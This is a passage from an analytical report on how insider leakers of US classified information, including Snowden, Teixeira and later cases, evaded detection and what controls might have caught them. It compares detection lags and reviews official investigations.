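In late March 2013 Snowden took a new job at the NSA through the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, analyzing attacks on American military networks. The job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk did not have the type of machine he needed to get files out. He drove back after hours to his old desk, in another NSA building 20 minutes away, where he had no work to do. Anyone who had compared his building entries with his new duties might have questioned these visits.

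### Reported missing on publication day

In December 2012, Snowden first tried to contact Glenn Greenwald, who would write the first article on the leaks in *The Guardian*. He contacted the filmmaker Laura Poitras a month later. On 15 May 2013 he asked Booz Allen for two weeks' unpaid leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong.

Snowden's leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to the NSA's security office on Wednesday 5 June, the day the first article appeared. On 9 June he publicly named himself as the source.

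The detection lag was nearly 11 months, from the start of Snowden's bulk copying to the day his employer reported him. Reuters dated his first downloads to April 2012, which would make the lag about 14 months. The NSA's investigators used their records to reconstruct how he had worked, but only after his employer had noticed he was missing and he had publicly explained why.

### Whether simple controls would have stopped him

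The House Intelligence Committee thought that "relatively simple changes" would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could take, or stopped him altogether. One was to automatically detect malicious use of tools such as Wget. The committee also wanted the NSA to disable removable storage on the machines of staff who didn't need it for work, and to require a second person whenever someone copied data to such storage.

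The committee was too optimistic about detecting the tools. Administrators used them legitimately, so software would have had to distinguish malicious use from ordinary use. The NSA's existing alerts and Snowden's colleagues had failed to do this. Disabling removable storage would have stopped an ordinary employee, but an administrator might well have needed it for work.

Two-person control is more convincing because it does not depend on the copying looking unusual. As at Manning's base, the second person might have approved anything, and several of Snowden's colleagues had already given him their passwords. But someone who lends a password does not see how it is used. A colleague who had to stand beside Snowden each time he copied files about programmes unrelated to his work would have had far more chances to become suspicious. Snowden might also have decided not to risk copying the files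 with someone watching.

After the leaks, the NSA adopted two-person control for removable storage. This was part of a security programme that auditors still found incomplete in 2016. Lonny Anderson, the agency's chief technology officer, told NPR that administrators would no longer do anything alone. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, cautioned that the agency also had to keep getting information quickly to the people who needed it.

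### How reliable the committee's account is

To avoid interfering with a future prosecution, the committee did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness. It also did not speak directly to his NSA colleagues and supervisors. Its staff instead interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The committee therefore received colleagues' recollections of Snowden through at least two other people, and the colleagues had usually read the headlines before being interviewed.

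Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received documents from Snowden, answered the committee's published summary point by point for The Century Foundation. The committee had written that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma and that he left the Army because of shin splints, not broken legs. Gellman had seen records showing that Snowden passed the equivalency test in 2004 and that Army doctors diagnosed stress fractures in both shins. He also doubted the claim that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test, because an engineer with Snowden's experience would hardly have needed them.

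Gellman acknowledged that he had a stake in the dispute, but his evidence about the diploma looks stronger. The full review, released three months after the summary, mentions in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen records of the diploma. The committee still pointed out that Snowden had written online in 2006 that he didn't have one. The dispute doesn't affect the dates of Snowden's database checks or the gaps in his reinvestigation, which are documented in government records.

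The committee wrote in its review that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, but this figure is uncertain. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report* (2016), arguing that the committee had counted what Snowden could have reached. Gellman quotes two senior intelligence officials who had said something similar. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything within reach. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded.

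Snowden wrote on Twitter that the figure instead came from a program called HEARTBEAT, for which he had collected documents with his managers' approval. If he was telling the truth, the same records mixed authorised and unauthorised copying, and the NSA's problem was even harder than the committee described.

The estimates also changed a lot over time. In October 2013 Reuters wrote of tens of thousands of documents, and four months later *The New York Times* put the number at roughly 1.7 million. In September 2013 Anderson had said the NSA knew "exactly" what Snowden got access to. By December, according to WGBH (2013), investigators had concluded that they might never know everything he took. Both statements can be true, because a log of the files someone opened doesn't show which ones they took. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million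 documents.

### An objection that formed after clearance

Snowden said he leaked because he believed the surveillance was wrong. If so, he seems to have reached that belief well after investigators first cleared him. In January 2009, someone using his screen name wrote in an online chat that officials who leaked to newspapers "should be shot", according to the Star Tribune's *Commenter with Snowden's screen name assailed leakers* (2013). Snowden had been at the CIA for more than two years by then.

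His doubts may have begun earlier than that remark suggests. Mavanee Anderson, who worked with him in Geneva, recalled that he was having "a crisis of conscience of sorts" there. In a February 2010 online post, reproduced in Salon's *Birth of a whistle-blower* (2014), he complained about people's obedience towards "spooky types". A co-worker from his first NSA posting, which was around the same time, remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance.

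Snowden later said his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, falsely told Congress that the NSA did not collect data on Americans. But Snowden had started copying eight months earlier and had already contacted both Greenwald and Poitras, so Clapper's testimony cannot be why he began. The committee emphasised a quarrel in June 2012. Snowden had installed a software update that crashed several servers, and when a manager sent a sarcastic email, he replied to everyone and copied in a senior executive. He was rebuked, apologised, and began the bulk downloads a few weeks later.

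Resentment may have played a part, but the manager had accepted his apology, and the quarrel cannot be the cause either if Reuters was right that the downloads began in April, before the quarrel. A gradual change of mind fits the evidence better than any single event. Vetting is also less likely to catch a gradual change, because there may be no particular day when truthful answers would have started to give him away.

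Asking Snowden's colleagues about him might not have helped. One in Hawaii remembered him defending Manning, but according to the House Intelligence Committee, the same person said that Snowden did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no qualms about the legality of its work. An investigator who heard all of that in 2012 could reasonably have taken his defense of Manning as an opinion about the news rather than a warning sign.

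More aggressive vetting for political doubts would mostly flag people who would never leak, because many cleared people have such doubts and very few leak. Mavanee Anderson thought that anyone intelligent enough for such work would have moments like Snowden's. The doubts may also be justified. As The Intercept pointed out, the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden exposed was later ruled illegal. An agency that treated unease about its programmes as a security risk would lose some of its more thoughtful staff and teach the rest to keep quiet, so it would know even less about who was unhappy.

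Another approach is to give people who object somewhere to go before they turn to a newspaper. The committee argued that Snowden already had this. He could have complained to an inspector general or to Congress under a 1998 law that covered contractors, and it found no evidence that he did, although he says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. But the committee conceded that the law did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, called the protections "complicated". Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, said the committee had itself killed an attempt to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors in 2012, according to emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?*

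Safer channels for reporting concerns would probably persuade some people not to leak, but they might not have satisfied Snowden. He objected to programmes that government lawyers had approved, and an inspector general would most likely have told him the programmes were legal.

After the leaks, the committee told the Director of National Intelligence to examine whether background checks should look for different information when screening for potential leakers than when screening for traditional security threats. To detect someone like Snowden, the checks probably have to rely on conduct that happens to accompany the person's objection to the NSA. Snowden had shown plenty of such conduct, and he conceded in a reply quoted by The Intercept that he may have been difficult to work with. A thorough reinvestigation in 2011 might well have stopped him for that reason. It would have found nothing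 on a well-liked administrator who had come to the same view of the NSA and kept it private.

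## The Teixeira leaks of 2022 to 2023

Investigators found something against Jack Teixeira in his background check, unlike those who missed most of what there was to find when they rechecked Snowden in 2011, but the government cleared him anyway. Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a reserve force that serves both the state and the Air Force. From early 2022 he passed secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to a chat group on Discord. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, when he was 21.

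The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2023) is the fullest official account of how Teixeira's unit handled him. The Secretary of the Air Force asked for an inquiry into the unit and its compliance with security rules, and left Teixeira's motives to the criminal investigators. The Air Force was investigating itself, and it had some reason to prefer a story about one disloyal airman in one badly run wing. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* reports that the Air Force finished the inquiry in August 2023 but informed Congress only in December, after learning that *The Washington Post* was about to publish its own investigation.

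### What the background check found

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game, but other students told the police otherwise. The local police then refused him a firearms card because of the remarks. He applied again in 2019 and 2020, the last time giving his position of trust in the United States government as a reason to trust him with a gun. Prosecutors cited this history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) to argue that he was too dangerous to release before trial.

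Teixeira had enlisted in September 2019, a few months after finishing school. The Air Force Inspector General found that his background check had turned up "some negative information". That probably included the suspension, since the local police had records of the incident. An adjudicator weighed the findings and approved him for access to Top Secret and compartmented material on 29 June 2021.

If the school incident was the main finding, the decision to clear him is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. The remarks were three years old and he was a boy when he made them. Under the guidelines, adjudicators should consider both facts.

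Denying Teixeira a clearance would have prevented the leak, but largely by accident, because his school and the police had worried that he might hurt someone, which is quite different from leaking documents. An adjudicator who rejected every applicant with a school suspension would also reject many people who would never leak anything, and one case is not enough to estimate how many.

### What his unit was not told

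Teixeira's unit learned only that he had passed his background check. The government does not routinely share investigators' findings with a new clearance holder's supervisors. The Air Force Inspector General listed this among the indirect causes of the leak and wrote that Teixeira's supervisors might have acted faster on later signs of trouble if they had known about the earlier ones.

A supervisor who catches a young technician taking notes on intelligence will probably assume he is curious, but might worry more after learning that the technician's background check had already raised concerns.

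Investigators depend on what applicants tell them, though, and applicants would have more reason to hide a suspension or a spell of counselling if they expected their future boss to read about it. A unit that knew about Teixeira's history at school might also have treated him as a suspect from his first week. One compromise would be to tell the unit that somebody needs closer supervision without explaining why.

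The Inspector General also found indications that Teixeira could have been subject to enhanced monitoring after he was cleared. This deserves more attention than the missing paperwork, because such monitoring could have started before he leaked anything. Automated checks of arrests and debts would have found nothing, since he was committing his offence at a desk in a secure building, but software that tracked what he opened on classified networks would have detected plenty of reportable activity by the spring of 2022.

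### Why a technician could read intelligence

Teixeira's main job was to maintain and repair the classified workstations of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. For this he had access to several classified systems, including the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a network that carries Top Secret intelligence. That access also let him read the intelligence on the network. According to the Air Force Inspector General, computer specialists need access to the network to do their work but do not need to read the intelligence on it.

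Teixeira is a simpler case than Snowden, whose duties included moving other people's files, so a large theft could look like routine work. Hardly anything Teixeira read had to do with fixing computers. A crude rule, such as flagging any technician who opened more than a handful of intelligence reports, would have caught him, probably without many false alarms.

Nobody at the wing seems to have enforced need to know, partly because people disagreed about what it meant. Some staff believed that anyone with the right clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever they found there. A 1995 presidential order defined need to know as a judgement by the person who holds a secret about whether somebody else needs it, but on a shared network there is often no such person to ask. The Inspector General found that only a limited number of newer standards also forbid people to seek out secrets their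 duties don't require.

The unit added to the confusion with a programme called "know your why", which encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the networks they maintained mattered. The Inspector General called this improper because the briefings went well beyond what a technician needed and made it awkward to question anyone's need to know. For example, a colleague who saw Teixeira reading about Ukraine might well have attended a briefing on Ukraine with him the week before.

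### From typed paragraphs to photographs

The government moved its date for the first leak earlier as the case went on. The original complaint dealt with posts from about December 2022. By August 2023 the FBI believed Teixeira had begun as early as February 2022, and after his guilty plea the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* gave the date as January 2022. The earlier dates fit what Teixeira told the group in March 2023, when he announced that he would stop and said he had been glad to cover the war for the past year.

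At first he posted text, retyping or rewriting what he had read. He was an administrator of the private Discord server where the group met, and he invited members to request subjects. In January 2023 he boasted that he had material on Israel, Syria, Iran and China as well as Ukraine, according to another filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). He also claimed that he had been assigned to intelligence gathering in the Middle East before the war, which is hard to reconcile with his job repairing workstations.

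Around the same time he began to post photographs of documents. According to the Air Force Inspector General, he reportedly said he was afraid that someone would catch him transcribing in the secure work area, so he took the documents home and photographed them there. By then a colleague had already caught him writing on a sticky note. Telling him to stop taking notes without removing his access may have pushed him towards a worse method. Members of the group said instead that he was annoyed at not being taken seriously, and both reasons could be true.

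The photographs were much more damaging than typed text because they were more believable. Strangers have little reason to believe a typed paragraph about troop movements just because someone says it is secret, but nearly all of the images showed official classification markings. Other users could also repost the images whole, and eventually they did.

Teixeira was arrested about 15 months after his first leak. For nearly all of that time, nobody in the government appears to have known about the leak. After *The New York Times* reported the breach on 6 April 2023, investigators took a week to find him, with help from Discord's billing records and interviews with people who knew him online, according to the Associated Press report *Suspect in military documents leak appears in court* (PBS, 2023).

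### Four incidents

Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behavior long before the FBI did. In July or August 2022, one of them saw him looking at intelligence on Top Secret sites and told his supervisor, but nobody made a written record of it.

On 15 September a member of the unit saw Teixeira reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. Someone confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it. By then he had been posting secrets for about eight months, and the note may well have been material for his next post. His supervisor and another colleague recorded the incident in a memorandum for record, an informal note kept on file. He was ordered to stop taking notes and looking into subjects he had no need to know about.

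On 25 October, Teixeira attended an intelligence briefing, where he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer other people's. Leaders in the room thought he was using information he should not have had and asked him how highly classified it was. He replied that it was classified but could also be found in public sources. The Air Force Inspector General wrote that it was not believed to be public. Teixeira then received a second memo and a second order to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. The memo told him to focus on his job, and VOA quoted it as describing him as "potentially ignoring the cease-and-desist order" from September.

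A colleague saw Teixeira reading intelligence again on 30 January 2023, which led to a third memo. More senior leaders of his squadron then learned about three of the four incidents. After some discussion, someone gave security officials what the Inspector General called a "substantially minimized version" of the concerns, without the memos. The officials had not heard of the matter before, and they made no further inquiries. By then, Teixeira had started posting photographs of classified documents.

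None of these colleagues seems to have suspected a leak. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, investigators found no evidence that anyone in his supervisory chain knew he was passing on secrets. Those around him saw a technician with an unusual interest in intelligence, and the wing encouraged technicians to take an interest in it.

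That explains the first incident and perhaps the second, but not the last two, which came after he received a direct order. He was ignoring instructions about Top Secret material, and his superiors could have suspended his access for that alone. As with Manning's violence in Iraq, they did not have to guess what he might do next.

### What the records showed

All four incidents came to light because colleagues happened to see or hear something. Computer records contained much more complete information about what Teixeira was reading.

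After Teixeira's arrest, the U.S. Department of Justice attached an audit to its detention motion and told the court that he had opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work since about February 2022. The FBI affidavit quoted by emptywheel also drew on records from two other agencies.

Nobody checked Teixeira's activity because his supervisor, the only person with a reason to look, could not see it, and the people elsewhere who could have seen it had no particular reason to look. An answer in September 2022 would have shown the supervisor at least seven months of reading about a war unrelated to the supervisor's network, and the response would probably have gone beyond a memo.

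The Air Force had set up its Counter-Insider Threat Hub to connect the two. The hub gathers signs of trouble from computer monitoring, audits, law enforcement, personnel and medical staff, and commanders. An airman with a concern is supposed to tell the wing's information protection office. That office passes it to its counterpart at the major command, the next large level of the Air Force, which files a report with the hub. The colleagues' concerns were therefore supposed to reach the hub through local security officials, but the squadron was withholding information from those officials.

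It is unclear how much the hub would have done. It could easily have dealt with threats of violence and suspected espionage before a vague report that a technician was reading too much. It would have been more likely to give prompt attention to a report that had three memos attached and said he had twice ignored an order.

The hub also did not identify Teixeira on its own. The Inspector General wrote that earlier reports, together with "the ability to proactively identify anomalous behavior", would have let the hub use its full capabilities. This suggests that in 2022 the hub either could not yet detect someone like him from the data alone or was not trying to.

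### Printing at night

Teixeira served on a night crew of three. When no intelligence mission was running, the crew were the only people in the facility, which was approved for storing Top Secret material outside safes. Their main tasks were to monitor the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones. One of them sometimes spent hours doing maintenance in another part of the building.

Nothing monitored what people printed, and the unit had no rules about printed material. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift had "ample opportunity" to browse intelligence sites and print large quantities without being noticed.

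After Manning, the Defense Department disabled disc-writing on most of its Secret-level machines, and after Snowden the NSA required a second person for copying to removable storage. Neither measure stops someone from carrying out paper in a jacket. Paper limits how much a person can carry, and Teixeira took hundreds of documents, compared with hundreds of thousands for Manning. But he chose them with an audience in mind, and a few pages on current troop positions can do more harm than many old cables.

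Print controls would have been cheap. A printer that releases a job only when a second crew member enters a code would have forced Teixeira to explain himself or find an accomplice. This might have prevented most of the photographs, but it would not have stopped the typed paragraphs that made up roughly the first year of the leak, because he needed only his memory or a scrap of paper to produce them.

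### Why colleagues kept it in the squadron

The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in the unit understood their duty to report Teixeira but intentionally did not report him fully. They feared that security officials might "overreact".

Given what Teixeira's colleagues believed, their fear was reasonable. Security officials might have taken away the access he needed to do his job, leaving a small crew short and perhaps ending the career of a 20-year-old who seemed merely too keen. Those consequences seemed certain and immediate, while they didn't expect any harm from staying silent. Manning's superiors had made a similar calculation when they kept an analyst they needed. Colleagues would probably report more readily if the usual first response were mild, such as suspending an account for a few days while somebody checked the logs.

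Discipline was also slow. Teixeira had been serving on federal orders since October 2021, so his local commanders had to coordinate any punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. They could discipline his colleagues on state orders themselves. Witnesses said that the extra step took time, so supervisors avoided it by giving verbal warnings or writing memos, and some airmen just accumulated memos. Three memos in five months look like a pattern when read together, but other people see an informal memo only if somebody sends it to them.

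Some members of the wing misunderstood the rules. Department-wide instructions were inconsistent about whether to report a security problem to a supervisor or to security staff. The rules for compartmented intelligence clearly required telling security staff, but people who had told a supervisor often thought they had done enough. This may excuse the colleagues who first spotted Teixeira, but not the three who understood the rules.

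Inspectors also held group sessions with 199 members of the wing about its attitude to security. Four in five thought the security training was ineffective. The wing taught it on one day each year, along with many other compulsory subjects. People described following each other through secure doors, ignoring badges, leaving classified terminals unlocked and trusting co-workers without checking what they were allowed to see.

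The complaint about training deserves some caution because the sessions took place after the arrest, when bad training was convenient to blame, and people in a group tend to agree with one another. The admissions about doors and terminals are more convincing because they reflected badly on the speakers. Better training would have made no difference to Teixeira, who had signed several agreements not to disclose secrets and took care to avoid being seen, but it might have helped the people sitting near him.

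Senior officers had not monitored security closely either. The Inspector General wrote that the wing's information security programme "lacked meaningful activity prior to 2023". Self-inspections since 2020 had found problems that leaders did not fix. They had put their effort into processing clearances and granting access, which kept the mission running.

### Would a report have stopped him?

The Air Force Inspector General argued that if any of the three had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and alerted the right authorities, cutting the leak short by several months. Nobody could have prevented the leak by reporting what they saw, because the first incident took place about six months after he began leaking.

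A full report after the sticky note incident in September 2022 would have come about four months before the photographs and seven months before the arrest. If security officials had acted on it promptly, the group would still have had the typed paragraphs, but it might never have seen a marked document, and the story might never have reached a newspaper. A report after the fourth incident would have saved at most ten weeks.

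It is too confident in another way, because it assumes that the security officials would have done their part, and the same investigators found these officials' programme ineffective. When the officials did hear something in early 2023, they apparently did not ask for the memos or a list of what he had been reading. The account they heard was watered down, which partly excuses them, but asking follow-up questions is part of the job. The Inspector General was more cautious at the end of the summary, writing only that the leak "may have been reduced by several months".

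Revoking his account would also have left him with everything he had already copied or remembered. He could have kept posting old material for some time, though it would probably have impressed his audience less, since he was offering news of a war in progress.

Preventing the leak altogether would have required action before January 2022. The adjudicator could have denied Teixeira a clearance, for reasons that had little to do with leaking. Giving technicians accounts that could service JWICS without opening the intelligence on it would have been more dependable, because it would have worked whatever the adjudicator decided and however reluctant Teixeira's colleagues were to report him. It might have slowed some repairs, and the owners of many intelligence sites would have had to set permissions they had previously done without.

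The U.S. Air Force said afterwards that it had improved how it enforces need-to-know rules for electronic and printed secrets, clarified who must report worrying behaviour, and made sure that security records follow people who transfer. None of the reforms it listed publicly would clearly give a unit the findings of a background check. The Defense Department also carried out a wider review.

### Discipline, prison and a court-martial

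Beginning in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranked from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action over the group's culture and compliance with policy. Two other commanders whom the Air Force had already suspended lost their posts permanently. The Air Force had taken the group off its intelligence mission when it identified Teixeira, and other units were still doing that work at the end of 2023.

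Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully keeping and passing on national defence information. That November a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. She told him that he had posted hundreds of documents over a year despite his training, and that it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

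The Air Force then tried him by court-martial at Hanscom Air Force Base in March 2025, on charges of obstructing justice and disobeying orders. In the days before his arrest he had told another user to delete all messages, and FBI agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home. He pleaded guilty to obstruction, and prosecutors dropped the other charge under a plea agreement, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. A contested trial on the second charge might have brought his supervisors into court to explain what they had told him to do and why they took no further action.

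Teixeira's lawyers asked for leniency, arguing that a toxic culture at the base, poor training and weak supervision had contributed to the leaks, Newsday reported. The Inspector General had reached similar conclusions about training and supervision, though neither forced him to post anything. The judge accepted the plea deal, which called for a dishonourable discharge and no further time in custody. She rejected the prosecution's request to add a reprimand and a demotion, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025).

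CBS News reported that Teixeira told the court-martial his punishment was worth it if he had saved one American, Russian or Ukrainian life, and that he called on President Trump and his administration to reverse his convictions. Little that he wrote during the leaks supports this account of his motives. He had taken requests, exaggerated his job and told the group that he was showing them something very few people ever get to see.

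## How other leakers were caught, and how long it took

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaked for four to fifteen months before anyone identified them. All three took a lot of material from networks that many other people could read. The cases below include people who took a single document, spied for a foreign government or never passed the secrets on, and such people might be easier or harder to find. Everyone in these cases had authorised access to secrets.

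### Six people had printed the report

Reality Winner began work as a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia in February 2017, with a Top Secret clearance. On 9 May she printed a Top Secret report that she had no need to read, and a few days later she mailed it to *The Intercept*. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency about an upcoming story and gave it a copy of the report.

According to FBI agent Garrick's (2017) *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report, then examined their desk computers. Only Winner's showed email contact with the outlet. She confessed to Garrick on 3 June.

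Some journalists blamed *The Intercept* for exposing Reality Winner, partly because its copy carried faint dots that can identify a printer. Fortune (2017) judged that the traces on her work computer did far more to expose her. Those records led to her within four days of the outlet's call, but they had been no help in the three weeks before it, probably because a single print job looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what the person's duties require.

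The FBI also found Asif Rahman quickly, at least counting from his October 2024 leak. He had worked at the CIA since 2016 and held a Top Secret clearance. On 17 October he printed two Top Secret documents about an American ally's plans against an adversary, photographed them and sent them on. By the next day they were on social media with their classification markings still visible. A grand jury indicted him on 7 November, and the FBI arrested him five days later as he arrived at work.

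The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* praises the speed of the investigation but does not explain how investigators found Rahman. The obvious guess is that they used print records. Rahman began deleting work from his computer after 17 October, which suggests he was worried about what was on it.

A former CIA employee had been leaking for months before he was caught. According to FFXnow's *Ex-CIA staffer and Vienna resident sentenced for sharing top secret information*, he copied at least 15 documents on three occasions in 2024 and carried them home in a backpack. Investigators took three weeks to trace the documents that strangers posted online, but nobody appears to have noticed when he took the earlier ones.

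### Matching reports to articles

Each leak gives investigators another list of readers to compare. Prosecutors brought two such cases in 2026, and the details below about both men are the government's allegations.

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor in Maryland, had held a Top Secret clearance in the Navy from 1995 and had worked as a contractor since 2002. In September 2025 he passed a course on unauthorised disclosure. On 28 October he searched for a Top Secret report about a foreign country, pasted screenshots of it into a blank Word document and printed the document. A list of print jobs would have shown only an untitled document.

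Perez-Lugones's employer had a system that could retrieve copies of the pages he printed. One screenshot had cut off part of a report, making one of its four closing bullet points illegible. Three days later *The Washington Post* published an article that quoted the other three. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) matched four more articles to reports that Perez-Lugones had opened. By 6 January 2026 investigators were watching him at his desk and following him home. They arrested him on 8 January, after finding a classified report in a lunch box in his car. A grand jury later indicted him for passing on and keeping secrets, according to the Department of Justice.

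The missing bullet point is unusually good evidence, but the investigation may not have started with it. Investigators would have needed a reason to look at his printouts, unless they searched every stored printout for phrases from the article. Johnson does not explain what first drew attention to him.

Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor, held a Top Secret clearance. Between March and October 2026 he opened five reports unrelated to his work and gave their contents to a journalist he was dating, who published them on Substack. The CIA referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on 23 October, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) reports that at most six people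 had visited the journalist's page from the government site where Brinksman worked, and that investigators identified only him as having both opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

Combining access lists works best when staff don't tend to read the same reports. Suppose an agency has 50,000 staff, one in a hundred opens any given report, and five reports leak. The access list for one report leaves 500 suspects. If people chose their reading at random, the chance that an innocent person had opened all five would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, so the leaker would almost certainly be the only suspect left.

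But people mostly read about their own subject. Suppose 40 analysts cover a country and each opens 80% of the reports about it. About 13 of them (40 × 0.8⁵) would have opened all five leaked reports. A leaker who stays within their own subject is therefore hard to distinguish from colleagues. One who searches outside it, as Brinksman and Perez-Lugones allegedly did, stands out once somebody compares the access records.

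### A theft the CIA learned of from WikiLeaks

The CIA had far fewer records to search when WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the agency's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is so wide because the network had no user activity monitoring and no robust audit logs.

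Even with better logs, the CIA might have struggled to identify the thief, because people on the network shared administrator passwords. The CIA also had no effective controls on removable storage there, and left old data open to users indefinitely.

The developers of the hacking tools kept them on a separate network that they ran themselves. The agency's central computing staff did not control that network, and had much stronger safeguards on the main office network. Unlike the network at Manning's base in Iraq, the developers' network had passed its security accreditation. It met every requirement then in force, but the theft still went unnoticed.

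The CIA also gave frequent personnel security reviews to privileged users on the office network, but not to privileged users or developers on separate networks like this one. The task force wrote that the agency had failed to act on warning signs about "a person or persons" with access, but the government has redacted the details.

The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. WikiLeaks had published older code when newer versions would have been easier to use, and the folder was better protected. Its size, several terabytes, also made it harder to take out. This evidence is limited because the task force was guessing from what WikiLeaks had not published, but it suggests that restricting access to the most valuable files worked even on a badly run network.

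Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, with the leak in June 2018. The jury at his first trial could not agree on the most serious charges, according to TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*. A second jury convicted him in 2022. The public can read parts of the task force's report only because lawyers used it as evidence in court, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

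### Two decades of documents at home

Harold Martin took classified material home for about twenty years. From December 1993 to August 2016, he worked for at least seven companies as a contractor to several agencies, including the NSA. Each agency required a clearance, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*. Clearance holders were reinvestigated every five to ten years, so he should have been checked again at least twice.

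A tip from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, seems to have led to Martin's arrest, although early accounts credited the NSA's tighter oversight after Snowden. Fortune (2019), citing Politico, reported that an account linked to Martin had sent cryptic Twitter messages to Kaspersky researchers, and that the company told the NSA. The American government later banned Kaspersky's software from its networks as a spying risk. Arkansas Online's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* reported that prosecutors accused Martin of taking at least 50 terabytes of data (roughly 500 million pages), including hacking tools.

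Martin pleaded guilty to keeping the material and received nine years in prison. The judge acknowledged there was no evidence he meant to pass it on, DW reported, so he may not count as a leaker. But agency access logs don't cover secrets kept in someone's house or email, where somebody else can steal them. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to keeping secrets and sharing them with relatives. Prosecutors said someone linked to Iran's government had accessed the material by hacking his personal email, according to Law360's *John Bolton Pleads Guilty In Classified Info Case*.

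### Spies with real and false customers

Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance, and supported the part of the agency that looks for insider threats. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, which news reports identify as Germany, and offered it secrets because he objected to the new American administration. He attached photographs of his identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Something else on one of the cards identified him, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

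The FBI received a tip about Laatsch's offer to a foreign government, and an agent answered in that government's place. Laatsch then copied intelligence by hand at his desk and took the notes out in his socks and lunch box. On 1 May he left a thumb drive containing nine documents in a park. On 29 May he handed over more than 20 others and the FBI arrested him, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. He pleaded guilty in August 2026.

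This is the only case here in which investigators identified the person before the first known removal, because the FBI was the customer. It is unclear whether the agency would have caught him on its own. Office cameras recorded him hiding the notes, but the footage prosecutors cited dates from after the tip. Copying by hand also leaves no print record, and a man in his job would have known that.

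Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than four weeks in 2022. Within about three months of leaving, he was trying to send secrets to someone he thought was a Russian agent but who worked for the FBI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*. A sting like this can work only if the would-be spy approaches a buyer where the FBI can find out.

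Abraham Lemma was a computer contractor with a Top Secret clearance who worked for the State Department and other agencies. From 2021 he used his administrator access to collect dozens of documents for his buyers, who were Ethiopian officials. Many of the documents were about the armed conflict in Ethiopia, and the FBI says the officials used the material in military operations. Lemma pleaded guilty on 3 November 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

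Lemma's case is also the only one here known to have begun without a tip about the person or the publication of what they took. Teixeira's arrest in April 2023 prompted the State Department to spend 60 days reviewing how it protected its most sensitive network, PBS reported. A department spokesman, quoted by HSToday, said the review turned up information suggesting that a contractor might have removed secrets and passed them on. He did not say whether this came from access logs, although a review of that kind probably examined them. The FBI arrested Lemma that August. If Teixeira had never posted anything, Lemma might have continued for much longer.

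### Detection lags compared

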